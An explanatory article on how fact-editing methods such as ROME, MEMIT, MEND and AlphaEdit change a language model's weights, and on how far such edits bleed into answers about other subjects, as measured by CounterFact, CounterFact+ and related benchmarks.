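# How editing one fact in a language model changes its answers about other subjects

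## How a fact is edited and how its spread to other subjects is measured

A fact edit is a targeted change to a trained language model that makes it give a new answer about one subject. For example, a model might complete "The Louvre is located in the city of" with "Paris" before an edit and "Rome" after it. Most editing methods, which researchers call editors, change a small share of the model's weights, the numbers set during training. Developers want fact edits because models go out of date and make mistakes, and retraining a large model to correct one fact is expensive.

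Editing the Louvre's location may also change the model's answers about other museums, such as the Musée d'Orsay in Paris or the British Museum in London, because the model uses many of the same weights to answer for them. If it now puts the Musée d'Orsay in Rome, the edit has changed a fact that nobody meant to change. An unwanted change in answers about a subject other than the edited one is called bleed, or "bleedover" in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022). Specificity is how far an edit leaves other facts unchanged. On their project page, Meng and colleagues explain that someone who learns that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome should not conclude that every other tourist attraction is there too.

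Tests of whether an edit spreads to other subjects mostly use counterfactual edits, which insert a false fact. A true fact may already have been in the training text, so a correct answer after the edit may not be due to the edit. Hardly any text says the Louvre is in Rome, so if a model edited to say this starts mentioning Rome in answers about other Paris museums, the edit is almost certainly the cause.

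### The feed-forward layer as a store of keys and values

Researchers split a stored fact into a subject (the Louvre), a relation (located in) and an object (Paris). To query a model for the object, they prompt it with the subject and relation and look at the probabilities of the next words. The model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes a vector (a list of numbers) for each token through a stack of layers. Every layer has an attention part, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward part, which processes each token separately. In the feed-forward part, one matrix and a simple nonlinear function turn the token's vector into a new vector k. A second matrix W then multiplies k, and the layer adds the result, Wk, to the token's vector.

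Meng and colleagues treat W as a memory. The input vector k is the key, which represents the subject. The output vector Wk is the value, which encodes properties of the subject, such as the Louvre's location. Researchers studying linear associative memories in 1972 already used a matrix to store pairs of vectors, choosing it so that multiplying it by each key gives a vector close to the corresponding value.

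"Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT" presents evidence for where a model looks up a fact, using an experiment called causal tracing. The experiment used 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, completes correctly. Adding noise to the tokens of the subject's name lowered the probability of the right object by 18.6 percentage points on average. The next step was to restore the clean version of one internal vector at a time and measure how much of the probability returned. Restoring the vector at layer 15 on the last subject token, the final word piece of the name, brought back 8.7 points. Restoring feed-forward outputs over a run of layers brought back at most 6.6 points at that token, compared with 1.6 for attention outputs.

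A model of this type processes text from left to right, so when it reaches "Louvre" in "The Louvre is located in", it has not yet processed the words that specify which property is needed. The value must therefore carry many properties of the museum, and attention in later layers selects the relevant one. The decisive token is usually the last one in the subject, but it was "Windows" in a sentence about Windows Media Player and part of "Mitsubishi" in one about Mitsubishi Electric's headquarters.

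### How ROME and MEMIT write a new fact

Meng and colleagues built the editor ROME (Rank-One Model Editing) on this picture. It is a locate-then-edit method, which picks the layers that seem to hold a fact and rewrites their weights using a formula. In GPT-2 XL, it changes W in one layer, number 18 of 48, and an edit takes about two seconds. Each edit has three steps.

The key for "Louvre" varies a little with the words before the name. ROME therefore runs the model on short random texts that end in the subject's name and averages the keys at the last subject token to get k\*. The implementation uses 20 texts, half of them five tokens long and half ten tokens long. Leaving the random texts out lowered ROME's overall editing score from 89.2 to 86.1.

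ROME then **searches for a value**, v\*, that would make the model answer "Rome". Without changing the weights yet, it replaces the layer's output at the last subject token with a trial vector and improves that vector by gradient descent for at most 20 steps. The objective rewards vectors that make "Rome" probable after the prompt and penalises changes in how the model continues "The Louvre is a", so that the model still treats the Louvre as a museum. The objective has no term for any other subject.

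**Insert the pair.** The matrix must now return v\* when it receives k\*. Many matrices would do that, and ROME takes the one that still fits the old pairs best. Put the old keys side by side as the columns of a matrix K, and the old values as the columns of V. If training left W as the least-squares fit, then WKKᵀ = VKᵀ. Minimising the same squared error under the condition Ŵk\* = v\* gives ŴKKᵀ = VKᵀ + Λk\*ᵀ for the new matrix Ŵ, where Λ is a vector still to be found. Subtract one equation from the other, write C for KKᵀ, and use the condition to solve for Λ:

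Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ, where Λ = (v\* − Wk\*) / (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k\*)

The addition is rank-one, meaning that it is one column vector times one row vector. C is the key covariance matrix. Nobody has a list of the keys that the model learned in training, so Meng and colleagues estimate C from 100,000 keys collected by running the model on Wikipedia articles. They include every token in the text, even commas and words like "the", not just subject names.

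MEMIT extends the method to thousands of facts at once and to several layers. In *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022) edit layers 3 to 8 of GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters. For each fact, MEMIT finds the vector that would lead the model to predict the new object if placed at the last subject token in layer 8. It then works upwards from layer 3, and each layer contributes a roughly equal part of the change. Because a change in one layer alters the input to the layers above it, MEMIT recomputes the keys before each update. *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) explains that, within a layer, ROME forces the new pair to hold exactly, while MEMIT minimises the total squared error over the old and new pairs. This gives one formula for a whole batch of facts, and the MEMIT experiments tested up to 10,000 edits.

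### What another subject receives

The ROME formula also gives the effect on any other subject. Take the Musée d'Orsay and call its key k. Before the edit the matrix returns Wk for it, and after the edit Ŵk. The difference is

Ŵk − Wk = (v\* − Wk\*) × (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k) / (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k\*)

The part in the first brackets is the whole change to the Louvre's value. The fraction after it is a single number called the interference ratio, which equals 1 for the Louvre's own key. If the ratio is 0 for the Musée d'Orsay, the edited matrix returns the same value for that museum as before. If it is 0.3, the museum's value changes by three tenths of the change that turned Paris into Rome. At the edited matrix, every other subject's value changes by some multiple of this same vector, so the new object, Rome, is the natural thing to look for in tests of bleed.

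Hu, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge in Superposition*, derive the same ratio and explain it as an overlap between rescaled keys. Multiply every key by C^(−1/2), a step called whitening, and keys from ordinary text have the same average squared size in every direction. The interference ratio is then the dot product of the two rescaled keys, divided by the squared length of the edited one. (They measured it too, and found values near zero for most pairs of subjects and near one for a few with similar names.)

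An example with two-number keys shows what C does. Let the Louvre's key be k\* = (1, 1). If C is the identity matrix, C⁻¹ changes nothing and the denominator is 1 + 1 = 2. Subjects with keys (1, 0) and (0, 1) each have a numerator of 1, so each receives 1/2 = 0.5 of the change. Now let C = diag(4, 1), meaning that the average squared size of keys in ordinary text is four times as large along the first axis as along the second. C⁻¹ is then diag(0.25, 1), so the denominator becomes 0.25 + 1 = 1.25. The subject with key (1, 0) now receives 0.25/1.25 = 0.2 of the change, and the subject with key (0, 1) receives 1/1.25 = 0.8.

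| Key of the subject | Share of the change, C = identity | Share of the change, C = diag(4, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1), the edited subject | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 0), along the common direction | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| (0, 1), along the rare direction | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| (1, −1), perpendicular to the edited key | 0 | −0.6 |

So the covariance matrix C reduces the edit's effect along directions that ordinary text uses often and increases it along directions that ordinary text uses rarely. This lowers the average effect on ordinary text. With these statistics, an even split of 0.5 and 0.5 would give an average squared share of 4 × 0.25 + 1 × 0.25 = 1.25, while the split of 0.2 and 0.8 gives 0.8, the lowest that any rank-one update can reach here. But a subject whose key lies along the rare direction is affected more. Museum names make up a tiny part of Wikipedia's tokens, and the formula gives them no special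 protection. *Beyond the Covariance Trap* (Liu, Si and colleagues, 2026) describes the same stretching of rare directions and argues that editors would do better without C, though others' results cast doubt on that claim.

The last row of the table shows that the cosine similarity between two keys can fail to predict bleed. The keys (1, 1) and (1, −1) are perpendicular, so their cosine similarity is zero, but with C = diag(4, 1) the second subject receives −0.6 of the change, which pushes it away from the new value. The ratio also depends on which subject is edited. Editing the subject at (0, 1) gives the subject at (1, 1) the full change, whereas editing the subject at (1, 1) gives the subject at (0, 1) only 0.8 of it. Predicting bleed from a ROME edit therefore requires the ratio itself, with the correct C and the edited subject's key in the denominator.

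MEMIT's formula behaves in much the same way. For a single new fact in a single layer, let a = k\*ᵀC⁻¹k and b = k\*ᵀC⁻¹k\*, where C now includes the weight that MEMIT gives to old facts. The other subject receives a/b of the change under ROME and a/(1 + b) under MEMIT. MEMIT also reduces the edited subject's share from 1 to b/(1 + b), which is only a little less than 1, so the ratio between the two shares is the same as in ROME. When many facts are edited in a batch, their contributions add up. *AnyEdit++* (2026) splits the total change at an edited key into a signal, which comes from that key's own fact, and "crosstalk" from all the other edits, each weighted by an overlap of the same kind. A subject that nobody edited receives only crosstalk. A hundred overlaps that are each too small to matter can therefore matter together, unless their effects cancel.

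A subject can receive a large share of the change and still keep its original answer. Later layers turn the edited layer's output into probabilities, and the model moves the Musée d'Orsay to Rome only if "Rome" overtakes "Paris". Suppose, as an invented example, that the model's raw score for Paris is 6 points higher than its score for Rome, that the full change would shift the difference by 10 points toward Rome, and that the effect grows in proportion to the share. A share of 0.5 then shifts the difference by 5 points, which leaves Paris ahead by 1. A share of 0.8 shifts it by 8 points, which puts Rome ahead by 2. Later layers are not linear, so the real effect need not be proportional, but interference that would change an answer with a small lead can still leave one with a large lead unchanged.

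Liu and colleagues measured this kind of slack for edited subjects in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Their "tolerance radius" is the length of the largest random disturbance to the new value at which the model still gives the new object more than a chosen share of the time, such as 90%. It averaged about 92.9 for edits of one fact and 23.3 when a single value was used for several new facts about the same subject. Random noise is a milder test than bleed, because bleed from a ROME edit is a scaled copy of a vector that the editor optimised to produce "Rome".

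### CounterFact and the neighbourhood score

The interference ratio describes only one matrix, so researchers also have to measure how the model's answers change. Early tests did this poorly. zsRE, a question-answering dataset used in several editing papers, tested specificity with one randomly chosen unrelated fact for each edit. GPT-2 XL answered 24.2% of these correctly before any edit, and between 23.2% and 24.9% after edits by seven different methods or variants. Meng and colleagues concluded that the score was not sensitive enough, because an edit is most likely to affect related subjects and random sampling seldom picks one. They built CounterFact to test those related subjects.

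CounterFact has 21,919 records. Each starts from a true fact in ParaRel, a collection of facts with handwritten prompt templates. The false object comes from other facts with the same relation, so a city is replaced by another city. To find neighbours, Meng and colleagues queried the Wikidata database for other subjects with the same relation and the same original object. For the Eiffel Tower, which is in Paris, these might include the Champs-Élysées and the Louvre. They then sampled ten prompts for each record. The dataset has 82,650 neighbour prompts in all. This is far fewer than ten times the number of records, presumably because records with the same relation and object draw on the same pool of prompts.

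One record changes the headquarters of Gazi University from Ankara to Glasgow. Its neighbour prompts are about the headquarters of other organisations based in Ankara, including the broadcaster TRT Haber, the Turkish Red Crescent, the Turkish Historical Society and the airline AnadoluJet. *Disentangling Knowledge Representations for Large Language Model Editing* (2025) reproduces another record, which changes the singer Selma Kurz's place of work from Vienna to London and has a neighbour prompt about where Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz worked.

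The neighbourhood score is the share of neighbour prompts on which the true object stays more probable than the newly inserted one:

neighbourhood score = share of neighbour prompts with P(true object) > P(new object)

If "Paris" is still more probable than "Rome" on eight of ten prompts after the Louvre edit, the score for that record is 80%. Researchers kept using this score for newer editing methods, and *MetaKE* (2026) defines specificity on CounterFact in the same way. *Detecting Edit Failures In Large Language Models* (2023) introduced a harder variant, CounterFact+, which puts the edited statement in front of each neighbour prompt.

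A score after an edit should be compared with the unedited model's score, because a score below 100% does not prove bleed. Before any edit, GPT-2 XL scored 78.1% and GPT-J 83.0%, so the models already preferred the false object to the true one on roughly one prompt in five. The true object's probability was on average only 5.0 percentage points above the false one's in the unedited GPT-2 XL, and 7.3 points in GPT-J. Meng and colleagues report this average difference alongside the score, which is useful because the score changes only when the two objects swap order. If "Paris" falls from 60% to 30% while "Rome" climbs to 20%, the score does not change. It also does not change if the model starts to answer "Madrid", provided that "Paris" remains more probable than "Rome".

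The choice of neighbours leaves a bigger gap. *SAKE* (2025) points out that they are always different subjects with the same relation and the same old object. The British Museum has the Louvre's relation but a different answer, London, so it can never be a neighbour of the Louvre. An edit might make "Paris" less likely as an answer to any question about location, or it might make "Rome" more likely for every building. Either edit would lower the score on Paris neighbours, but only the second could change the model's answer about the British Museum. CounterFact can't distinguish between the two. Its neighbour prompts also never ask about a second relation, such as who designed the Musée d'Orsay.

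### Three routes to another subject

An edit can reach another subject through a shared relation. The prompts for the Louvre and for the British Museum can both end in "is located in the city of", and an editor that makes "Rome" likely after those words, whatever the subject, will affect both. ROME takes its key from the subject's name, so its edits are unlikely to spread this way when the name comes first in the sentence. They are more likely to do so with a prompt such as "The headquarters of Gazi University is in", because the model has already read "headquarters" when it reaches the name, and the key may contain some trace of that word.

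An edit may spread between subjects because their names share tokens. The British Museum and the Science Museum both end in "Museum", so ROME would read both keys at that word. How far apart the keys lie depends on how well attention in earlier layers has mixed in the preceding words. Louvre Abu Dhabi shares a word with the Louvre but has a different last token. By this reasoning, an edit to the Louvre should be less likely to affect it than the shared word suggests, at least where the last token is decisive.

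Subjects can be related in meaning without sharing a word in their names. The Louvre and the Musée d'Orsay are both art museums in Paris, and a model that has learned to treat them alike may well give them overlapping keys. Meng and colleagues chose CounterFact's neighbours because they expected subjects with the same relation and object to lie close together inside the model, and so to be affected most when an editor rewrites one of them.

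In practice, the routes are hard to tell apart. The Musée d'Orsay shares the Louvre's relation, city and line of business, so if an edit that places the Louvre in Rome also makes the model place the Musée d'Orsay there, any of the three could be responsible. Separating them requires pairs of subjects that have one thing in common and little else. The record for Gazi University contains some by accident, since two of its neighbours are the football clubs MKE Ankaragücü and Gençlerbirliği, which share little with the university except being based in Ankara. None of its neighbours is another university.

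## Pierre Curie's field changed to medicine: which editors also change other scientists

In 2022, Meng and colleagues used five editors to insert into GPT-2 XL the false claim that Pierre Curie's area of work is medicine, then compared what the edited models wrote about Curie and Robert Millikan. Both men were physicists, but their names have no word in common, so if an edit to Curie also changes what a model writes about Millikan, a similar name can't be the reason.

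The unedited model wrongly described Millikan as an astronomer, but a change from that answer still shows that the edit affected him. After an edit by KE (Knowledge Editor), the model gave his area of work as medicine and said he went to medical school. After MEND (Model Editor Networks with Gradient Decomposition), it also gave medicine and described him as an expert on the immune system. After fine-tuning, it described him as a researcher on the physical and biological aspects of the mind. After ROME's edit, it still said he worked in astronomy and astrophysics.

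It is unclear which kind of fine-tuning changed the model's answer about Millikan. The paper's text attributes the sample to constrained fine-tuning, but the figure labels it plain fine-tuning. The figure is probably right, because the same passage lists plain fine-tuning among the editors with poor specificity, and constrained fine-tuning did much better in the full test.

The edited models' text about Curie himself helps explain the failure. MEND's model wrote that his expertise was in medicine, but when prompted about his collaborators, it wrote that he discovered the neutron with the physicist Henri Becquerel. KE's model still wrote that he discovered polonium when the prompt began "My favorite scientist is". Some prompts about Curie therefore didn't produce the new answer, although a question about Millikan's area of work did. The edit's effect seems to have depended more on the wording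 of the question than on the name in it. Meng and colleagues selected these samples for display, so the samples can't show how often this happens.

### How the other editors change the weights

**Plain fine-tuning** continues ordinary training on a single sentence. Gradient descent raises the probability of "medicine" after "Pierre Curie's area of work is" by changing only the matrix W in one layer (layer 1 in GPT-2 XL, layer 21 in GPT-J). Training stops when the loss, −log P("medicine"), falls to 0.03, which corresponds to a probability of about 97%.

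**Constrained fine-tuning** does the same in layer 0, but after each step it brings every weight back to within 0.0005 of its original value in GPT-2 XL, or 0.00005 in GPT-J. Meng and colleagues chose the layers and limits by trying several on 50 CounterFact records. They based the choice partly on the neighbourhood score, so they did not put fine-tuning at a disadvantage on specificity.

**KE and MEND** each use a second network, trained in advance, that turns the gradient for one fact into a change to the model's weights. KE's network predicts a rank-one change. MEND's network splits the gradient into vectors, transforms them, and changes some of the last few layers. An edit takes about a tenth of a second, but training the second network takes hours or days.

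**Knowledge Neurons** looks for the neurons (individual entries of the key vector) that contribute most to the model's original answer. It narrows thousands of candidates to about 1,000 and then to ten or fewer, and adds scaled word embeddings to those neurons' rows of W. The same addition applies to any other subject that activates those neurons.

A little algebra shows why fine-tuning can teach the model that a relation now has a new answer. Leaving aside the rescaling done by the optimiser, one step of gradient descent changes W by

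ΔW = −η(δ₁k₁ᵀ + δ₂k₂ᵀ + … + δₙkₙᵀ)

There is one term for each token in the prompt. Here kₜ is the key at token t, δₜ is the error signal that reaches that token, and η is the step size. In another prompt, a token with key k therefore receives

ΔWk = −η(δ₁(k₁ᵀk) + δ₂(k₂ᵀk) + … + δₙ(kₙᵀk))

The prompt about Millikan also contains the words "area of work is". By layers 0 and 1, attention has mixed little of the scientist's name into those words, so their keys should be much the same in both prompts. If so, the part of the change that depends on those keys will affect the answer about Millikan almost in full. As an invented example, suppose the full change raises the raw score of "medicine" by 12 points, half through Curie's name and half through the shared words, and that "physics" leads by 4 points for Millikan before the edit. The shared words alone raise "medicine" by 6 points, which puts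 it ahead by 2. Gradient descent does nothing to prevent this because the loss has no term for Millikan.

KE and MEND start from the same gradient. MEND also edits the last layers, where the model is close to producing its next word, and its internal states for questions about two scientists' fields may be very similar there. ROME uses only the key at the last subject token, and Millikan's name gives a different key. When Meng and colleagues tried ROME's formula at other tokens and layers, edits at earlier or later tokens spread to neighbours, failed on rewordings of the edited fact, or both. The best results came from the last subject token in the middle layers, so ROME's specificity depends on where it reads the key as well as on the formula.

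### The 2022 scores

The full comparison tested one edit at a time, using 7,500 CounterFact records on GPT-2 XL and 2,000 on GPT-J. In the table, efficacy is the share of edits after which the model assigns the new object a higher probability than the true one, and the paraphrase score is the same share on reworded prompts. The last column compares the neighbourhood score with that of the unedited model.

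| Model and editor | Efficacy | Paraphrase score | Neighbourhood score | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, unedited | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 | |
| Plain fine-tuning | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 | −37.7 |
| Constrained fine-tuning | 99.1 | 48.7 | 70.3 | −7.8 |
| Knowledge Neurons | 28.7 | 28.0 | 72.9 | −5.2 |
| KE | 84.3 | 75.4 | 30.9 | −47.2 |
| KE, trained on CounterFact | 99.9 | 95.8 | 6.9 | −71.2 |
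| MEND | 99.1 | 65.4 | 37.9 | −40.2 |
| MEND, trained on CounterFact | 100.0 | 97.0 | 5.5 | −72.6 |
| ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 | −2.7 |
| GPT-J, unedited | 16.3 | 18.6 | 83.0 | |
| Plain fine-tuning | 100.0 | 96.6 | 10.3 | −72.7 |
| Constrained fine-tuning | 99.6 | 47.9 | 78.6 | −4.4 |
| MEND | 97.4 | 53.6 | 53.9 | −29.1 |
| ROME | 99.9 | 99.1 | 78.9 | −4.1 |

The unedited model scored 78.1, so ROME's score of 75.4 does not mean that its edits changed a quarter of the neighbours. ROME lowered the score by 2.7 points, while plain fine-tuning lowered it by 37.7. A score below 50 means that the model prefers the new object to the true one for most neighbours. After edits by MEND trained on CounterFact, the model preferred the new object on 94.5% of prompts. On average, these edits left the new object 69.9 percentage points more probable than the true one.

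An editor that did nothing would have a neighbourhood score of 78.1 on GPT-2 XL, higher than every editor in the table, so the score means little unless efficacy is reported with it. Knowledge Neurons has the second-best neighbourhood score, but it raised efficacy only from 22.2 to 28.7. Most of its edits failed, so they had little effect that could spread to other subjects.

On GPT-J, constrained fine-tuning matched ROME's neighbourhood score within margins of error of 1.2 points, and it disturbed neighbours slightly less when measured by average probability. Its small weight changes limited the damage to neighbours, but its edits carried over to fewer than half of the reworded prompts, compared with 99.1% for ROME. Training KE and MEND on CounterFact raised their paraphrase scores above 95 but made their neighbourhood scores collapse, as one would expect if they had learned to give the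 new object whenever the relation came up.

The zsRE test detected almost none of this. MEND lowered GPT-2 XL's neighbourhood score by 40.2 points but barely changed its zsRE specificity. One zsRE record is about the year the Panzer 58 tank was commissioned, and its check question is about when the Wave Hill walk-off, an Australian strike, ended. An edited model that answered "1958" to every question about commissioning dates would still pass this check.

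The zsRE questions are also a poor measure of what a model knows. In *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked an unedited Llama 3 8B Instruct 2,000 of these questions, and only about 33% of its answers agreed with the dataset. The usual scoring method gives the model the earlier tokens of the correct answer and checks whether it predicts the next one. The model scored 40.6% on the questions where it agreed with the dataset and 37.6% on the others. Much of the score therefore reflects how predictable an answer's wording is, and an edit can change many facts without affecting that predictability.

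### Single edits on newer models

Newer tests only partly support the ranking from the 2022 comparison. ROME still makes far more successful edits than constrained fine-tuning, but MEMIT and AlphaEdit generally disturb other facts less than ROME. AlphaEdit is a locate-then-edit method that restricts weight changes to directions little used by a sample of facts it should preserve.

*The Anatomy of an Edit* (2026) tested 120 CounterFact edits. On Llama 2 7B, ROME and MEMIT both had an efficacy of 1.00, with specificity of 0.91 and 0.94 respectively. On GPT-2 XL, MEMIT had a specificity of 0.99, compared with 0.86 for ROME. But MEMIT's efficacy there was only 0.81 and its paraphrase score 0.45, so its higher specificity may be partly due to weaker edits. These figures shouldn't be compared with the 2022 table. Unedited GPT-2 XL scores 78.1 on specificity by the original definition, so the 0.99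 probably measures something else, such as agreement with the unedited model.

ROME also works on diffusion language models, which fill in masked words instead of writing strictly from left to right. In *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026), a ROME-based editor reached 94.8% efficacy on Dream-7B with a neighbourhood specificity of 74.5%. The result is similar to ROME's on GPT-2 XL, though the two models may have started from different baselines.

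The broadest recent comparison, *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models* (Ren, Song and colleagues, 2026), uses a different test. The edited model writes a full answer, and another model judges whether it matches the reference. The locality score is the share of correct answers to questions unrelated to the edit, so it does not separate out questions about the same relation for other subjects. The models get most of these unrelated questions wrong even before any edit, so the score starts low.

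The unedited Qwen3-14B answered 11.7% of the unrelated zsRE questions correctly. A single ROME edit reduced this to 6.0%, and constrained fine-tuning reduced it to 5.6%. The two methods differed much more in efficacy, which was 68.5% for ROME and 18.8% for fine-tuning. Like Knowledge Neurons in 2022, MEND scored well on locality (10.9%) because it failed to edit. Its efficacy was 1.7%, below the unedited model's 2.2%.

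MEND did better than ROME on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a model trained to reason at length before answering. Both had 36% efficacy on zsRE, but MEND's locality was 10.5%, compared with 3.0% for ROME and 15.5% before editing. In 2022, ROME had done better than MEND. The choice of questions may partly explain the change, because in 2022 MEND did poorly on subjects that share the edited relation, and unrelated questions rarely test that.

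An editor's settings also affect how much damage it does. When Ren and colleagues raised AlphaEdit's penalty on large weight changes from 1 to 10, locality for single edits to Llama 3.1 8B Instruct rose from 10.6% to 15.9% on a dataset of counterfactual edits, but efficacy fell from 65.0% to 44.9%. Comparing editors at one setting each therefore partly measures how strongly each one edits.

A small difference in CounterFact's neighbourhood score is also weak evidence that one editor protects other subjects better than another. Liu and colleagues found that common specificity scores correlate only weakly with the strength of the term that protects other facts in locate-then-edit formulas. They propose comparing the model's full output probabilities before and after the edit, which would also detect changes that leave the true object more probable than the new one.

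### Repeated edits

ROME's good results in 2022 were for one edit at a time. If a developer keeps editing the same model, the changes add up, and ROME loses its advantage within a few dozen edits. The table gives percentage locality, with percentage efficacy in brackets, for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on zsRE as Ren and colleagues increased the number of edits. Before editing, locality was about 14%.

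| Editor | 1 edit | 10 edits | 50 edits | 500 edits | 1,000 edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 13 (83) | 13 (83) | 11 (83) | 11 (80) | 10 (74) |
| MEMIT | 10 (79) | 9 (74) | 10 (75) | 11 (71) | 0 (0) |
| ROME | 7 (80) | 6 (73) | 0 (2) | 0 (2) | 0 (0) |
| MEND | 9 (18) | 0 (0) | 0 (0) | 0 (0) | 0 (0) |

Constrained fine-tuning also fell to zero on this model by the end of the full dataset. AlphaEdit lasted longest, but a full run of edits on the counterfactual dataset reduced its locality from 30.2% to 1.3%.

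The editors rank similarly on CounterFact. In *Multiplicative Orthogonal Sequential Editing for Language Models* (2026), ROME and MEMIT scored zero on all three measures after 4,000 successive edits to Qwen2.5-7B, while AlphaEdit scored at least 0.84 on each. Single-edit tests do little to predict such a collapse. Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Hidden Instabilities in Model Editing via Uncertainty Quantification*, argue that least-squares edits cannot in general be isolated from unrelated activations, and that the usual locality scores can miss the interference while it is still small.

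Suresh and Hariharan (2026) report the most useful recent neighbourhood scores in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*. They made 2,000 CounterFact edits to each of eight models, in batches of 100. Their score for unedited GPT-2 XL, 78.05, matches the 2022 score, so the two sets of figures are comparable.

| Model | Efficacy after 2,000 edits | Neighbourhood score before | Neighbourhood score after | Change, in whole points |
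|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 99.8 | 84.0 | 80.0 | −4 |
| GPT-J | 99.8 | 83.4 | 75.7 | −8 |
| GPT-2 XL | 99.5 | 78.1 | 66.1 | −12 |
| Llama 3 8B | 99.3 | 89.5 | 69.0 | −21 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 97.5 | 87.1 | 66.5 | −21 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 91.7 | 85.1 | 60.0 | −25 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 45.3 | 86.1 | 55.2 | −31 |
| Phi-3 3.8B | 48.9 | 54.5 | 49.7 | −5 |

GPT-2 XL lost 12 points after 2,000 AlphaEdit edits and 2.7 after a single ROME edit. GPT-J lost 8 and 4. The AlphaEdit losses are modest for so many edits, but the three Llama models lost 21 to 25 points, so how well AlphaEdit protects other subjects depends heavily on the model.

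Phi-3 lost only 5 points because the unedited model barely preferred true objects to false ones and so had little to lose. Its efficacy was 46.4 before editing and hardly changed afterwards. Fewer than half of Gemma 2's edits succeeded, and it still lost 31 points. Suresh and Hariharan suspect the cause is an extra normalisation step after Gemma's feed-forward layers, which rescales the change the editor calculated.

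The zsRE scores again did not reflect the damage. After 2,000 zsRE edits, specificity rose from 31.9% to 32.9% on Llama 3 8B and from 37.2% to 46.3% on Qwen2.5 3B. The edits probably made Qwen better at giving the short answers that the test requires, rather than teaching it the answers to unrelated questions.

After 5,000 CounterFact edits, the four models tested had fallen to neighbourhood scores between 46.7 and 51.4 and efficacy scores between 48.2 and 49.2. A model that chose at random between the true and false objects would score 50 on both measures, so these models had probably lost most of the information the test measures. At 10,000 edits, GPT-J recovered to 97.8 for efficacy and 62.2 for neighbours. Damage that builds up edit by edit should not reverse like this, and Suresh and Hariharan leave open whether the recovery is real or an artefact of the evaluation.

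Nearly all of these scores come from dense models, which use all their weights for every token. Many current open models are mixtures of experts, in which a router sends each token to a few of many feed-forward blocks, called experts. Qwen3-30B-A3B, for example, uses 8 of 128. Gu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *MoEEdit*, point out that an edit in one layer changes the input to routers in later layers, which may then select different experts. The model could therefore change its answer about another subject even if the experts that now process that subject were never edited.

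## The Louvre moved to Rome: answers about others when the Louvre is mentioned first

Most of these scores come from prompts that name only one subject. ROME and MEMIT do far worse when the edited subject comes up just before a question about something else, as it may in a conversation or a long document. In *Detecting Edit Failures In Large Language Models*, Jason Hoelscher-Obermaier, Julia Persson and colleagues used ROME to change the Louvre's location to Rome in GPT-2 medium, a model with 355 million parameters. When a prompt mentioned the Louvre first, the edited model completed "Obama was born in" with "Rome".

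Barack Obama's name shares no words with the Louvre's, and the question is about a birthplace, which is a different relation. Mentioning the Louvre also raised the model's raw scores for words associated with Rome, such as "Vatican". The highest raw score was well above what it was before the edit, so the edit seems to have done more than replace Paris with Rome. Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues call this the problem of "loud facts".

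*But is it really in Rome?*, a blog post about ROME's limitations, quotes a similar prompt from a hackathon project: "Louvre is cool. Barack Obama is from". The edited model completed this with "Rome" too. The prompt doesn't contain the word "Rome", so the model can't have copied it. These examples are hand-picked, so they don't show how often an edit has this effect. Readers can try other prompts on a GPT-2 XL model with the same edit, which the user jas-ho has published on the model-sharing site Hugging Face.

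### CounterFact+ and the neighbourhood KL divergence

The neighbour prompts in standard CounterFact don't mention the edited subject, so they can't show whether mentioning it first changes the model's answers about other subjects. CounterFact+ adds the edited statement to the start of each neighbour prompt. For example, one record changes the mother tongue of the French actress Danielle Darrieux from French to English, and its neighbours are other French speakers, such as Montesquieu and Léon Blum. The standard prompt for Montesquieu is "The native language of Montesquieu is". CounterFact+ puts a sentence before it giving Darrieux's mother tongue as English.

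The neighbourhood score compares only two words, so it would miss a rise in "Vatican". Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues therefore added the neighbourhood KL divergence (NKL), which compares the edited and unedited models' probabilities for every possible next token after the same prompt:

NKL = Σ P(w) log(P(w) / P\*(w))

Here P(w) is the unedited model's probability for token w, P\*(w) is the edited model's, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. NKL is 0 if the edit doesn't change these probabilities, and researchers average it over the neighbour prompts. Suppose the unedited model locates the Musée d'Orsay in Paris with 50% probability, in Rome with 10% and in the Vatican with 10%, and an edit moves 20 percentage points from Paris to the Vatican. Paris is still more likely than Rome, so the neighbourhood score doesn't change, but NKL rises from 0 to 0.5 × log(0.5/0.3) + 0.1 × log(0.1/0.3),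 or about 0.15.

### How much of the fall is copying?

The table gives neighbourhood scores for single edits, with and without the preceding statement. The last column shows each edited model's drop in score minus the unedited model's drop.

| Model and editor | Without the statement | With the statement | Fall, in points | Fall beyond the unedited model's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, unedited | 0.83 | 0.63 | 20 | |
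| Constrained fine-tuning | 0.79 | 0.54 | 25 | 5 |
| ROME | 0.79 | 0.33 | 46 | 26 |
| MEMIT | 0.82 | 0.40 | 42 | 22 |
| GPT-2 XL, unedited | 0.78 | 0.52 | 26 | |
| Constrained fine-tuning | 0.71 | 0.38 | 33 | 7 |
| ROME | 0.76 | 0.14 | 62 | 36 |
| MEMIT | 0.77 | 0.32 | 45 | 19 |

Editing may not explain the whole drop, because the unedited models' scores fall too. The preceding statement contains the new object, and language models tend to repeat words from the prompt. If the prompt first states that Darrieux's mother tongue is English, an unedited GPT-J may answer "English" for Montesquieu by copying. Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues concede that this probably affects their scores.

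However, copying explains less than half of the fall for ROME and MEMIT on GPT-J. After subtracting the unedited model's fall, 26 of ROME's 46 points and 22 of MEMIT's 42 remain, compared with 5 of 25 for constrained fine-tuning. This subtraction assumes that copying lowers the score equally in edited and unedited models, which may not be true.

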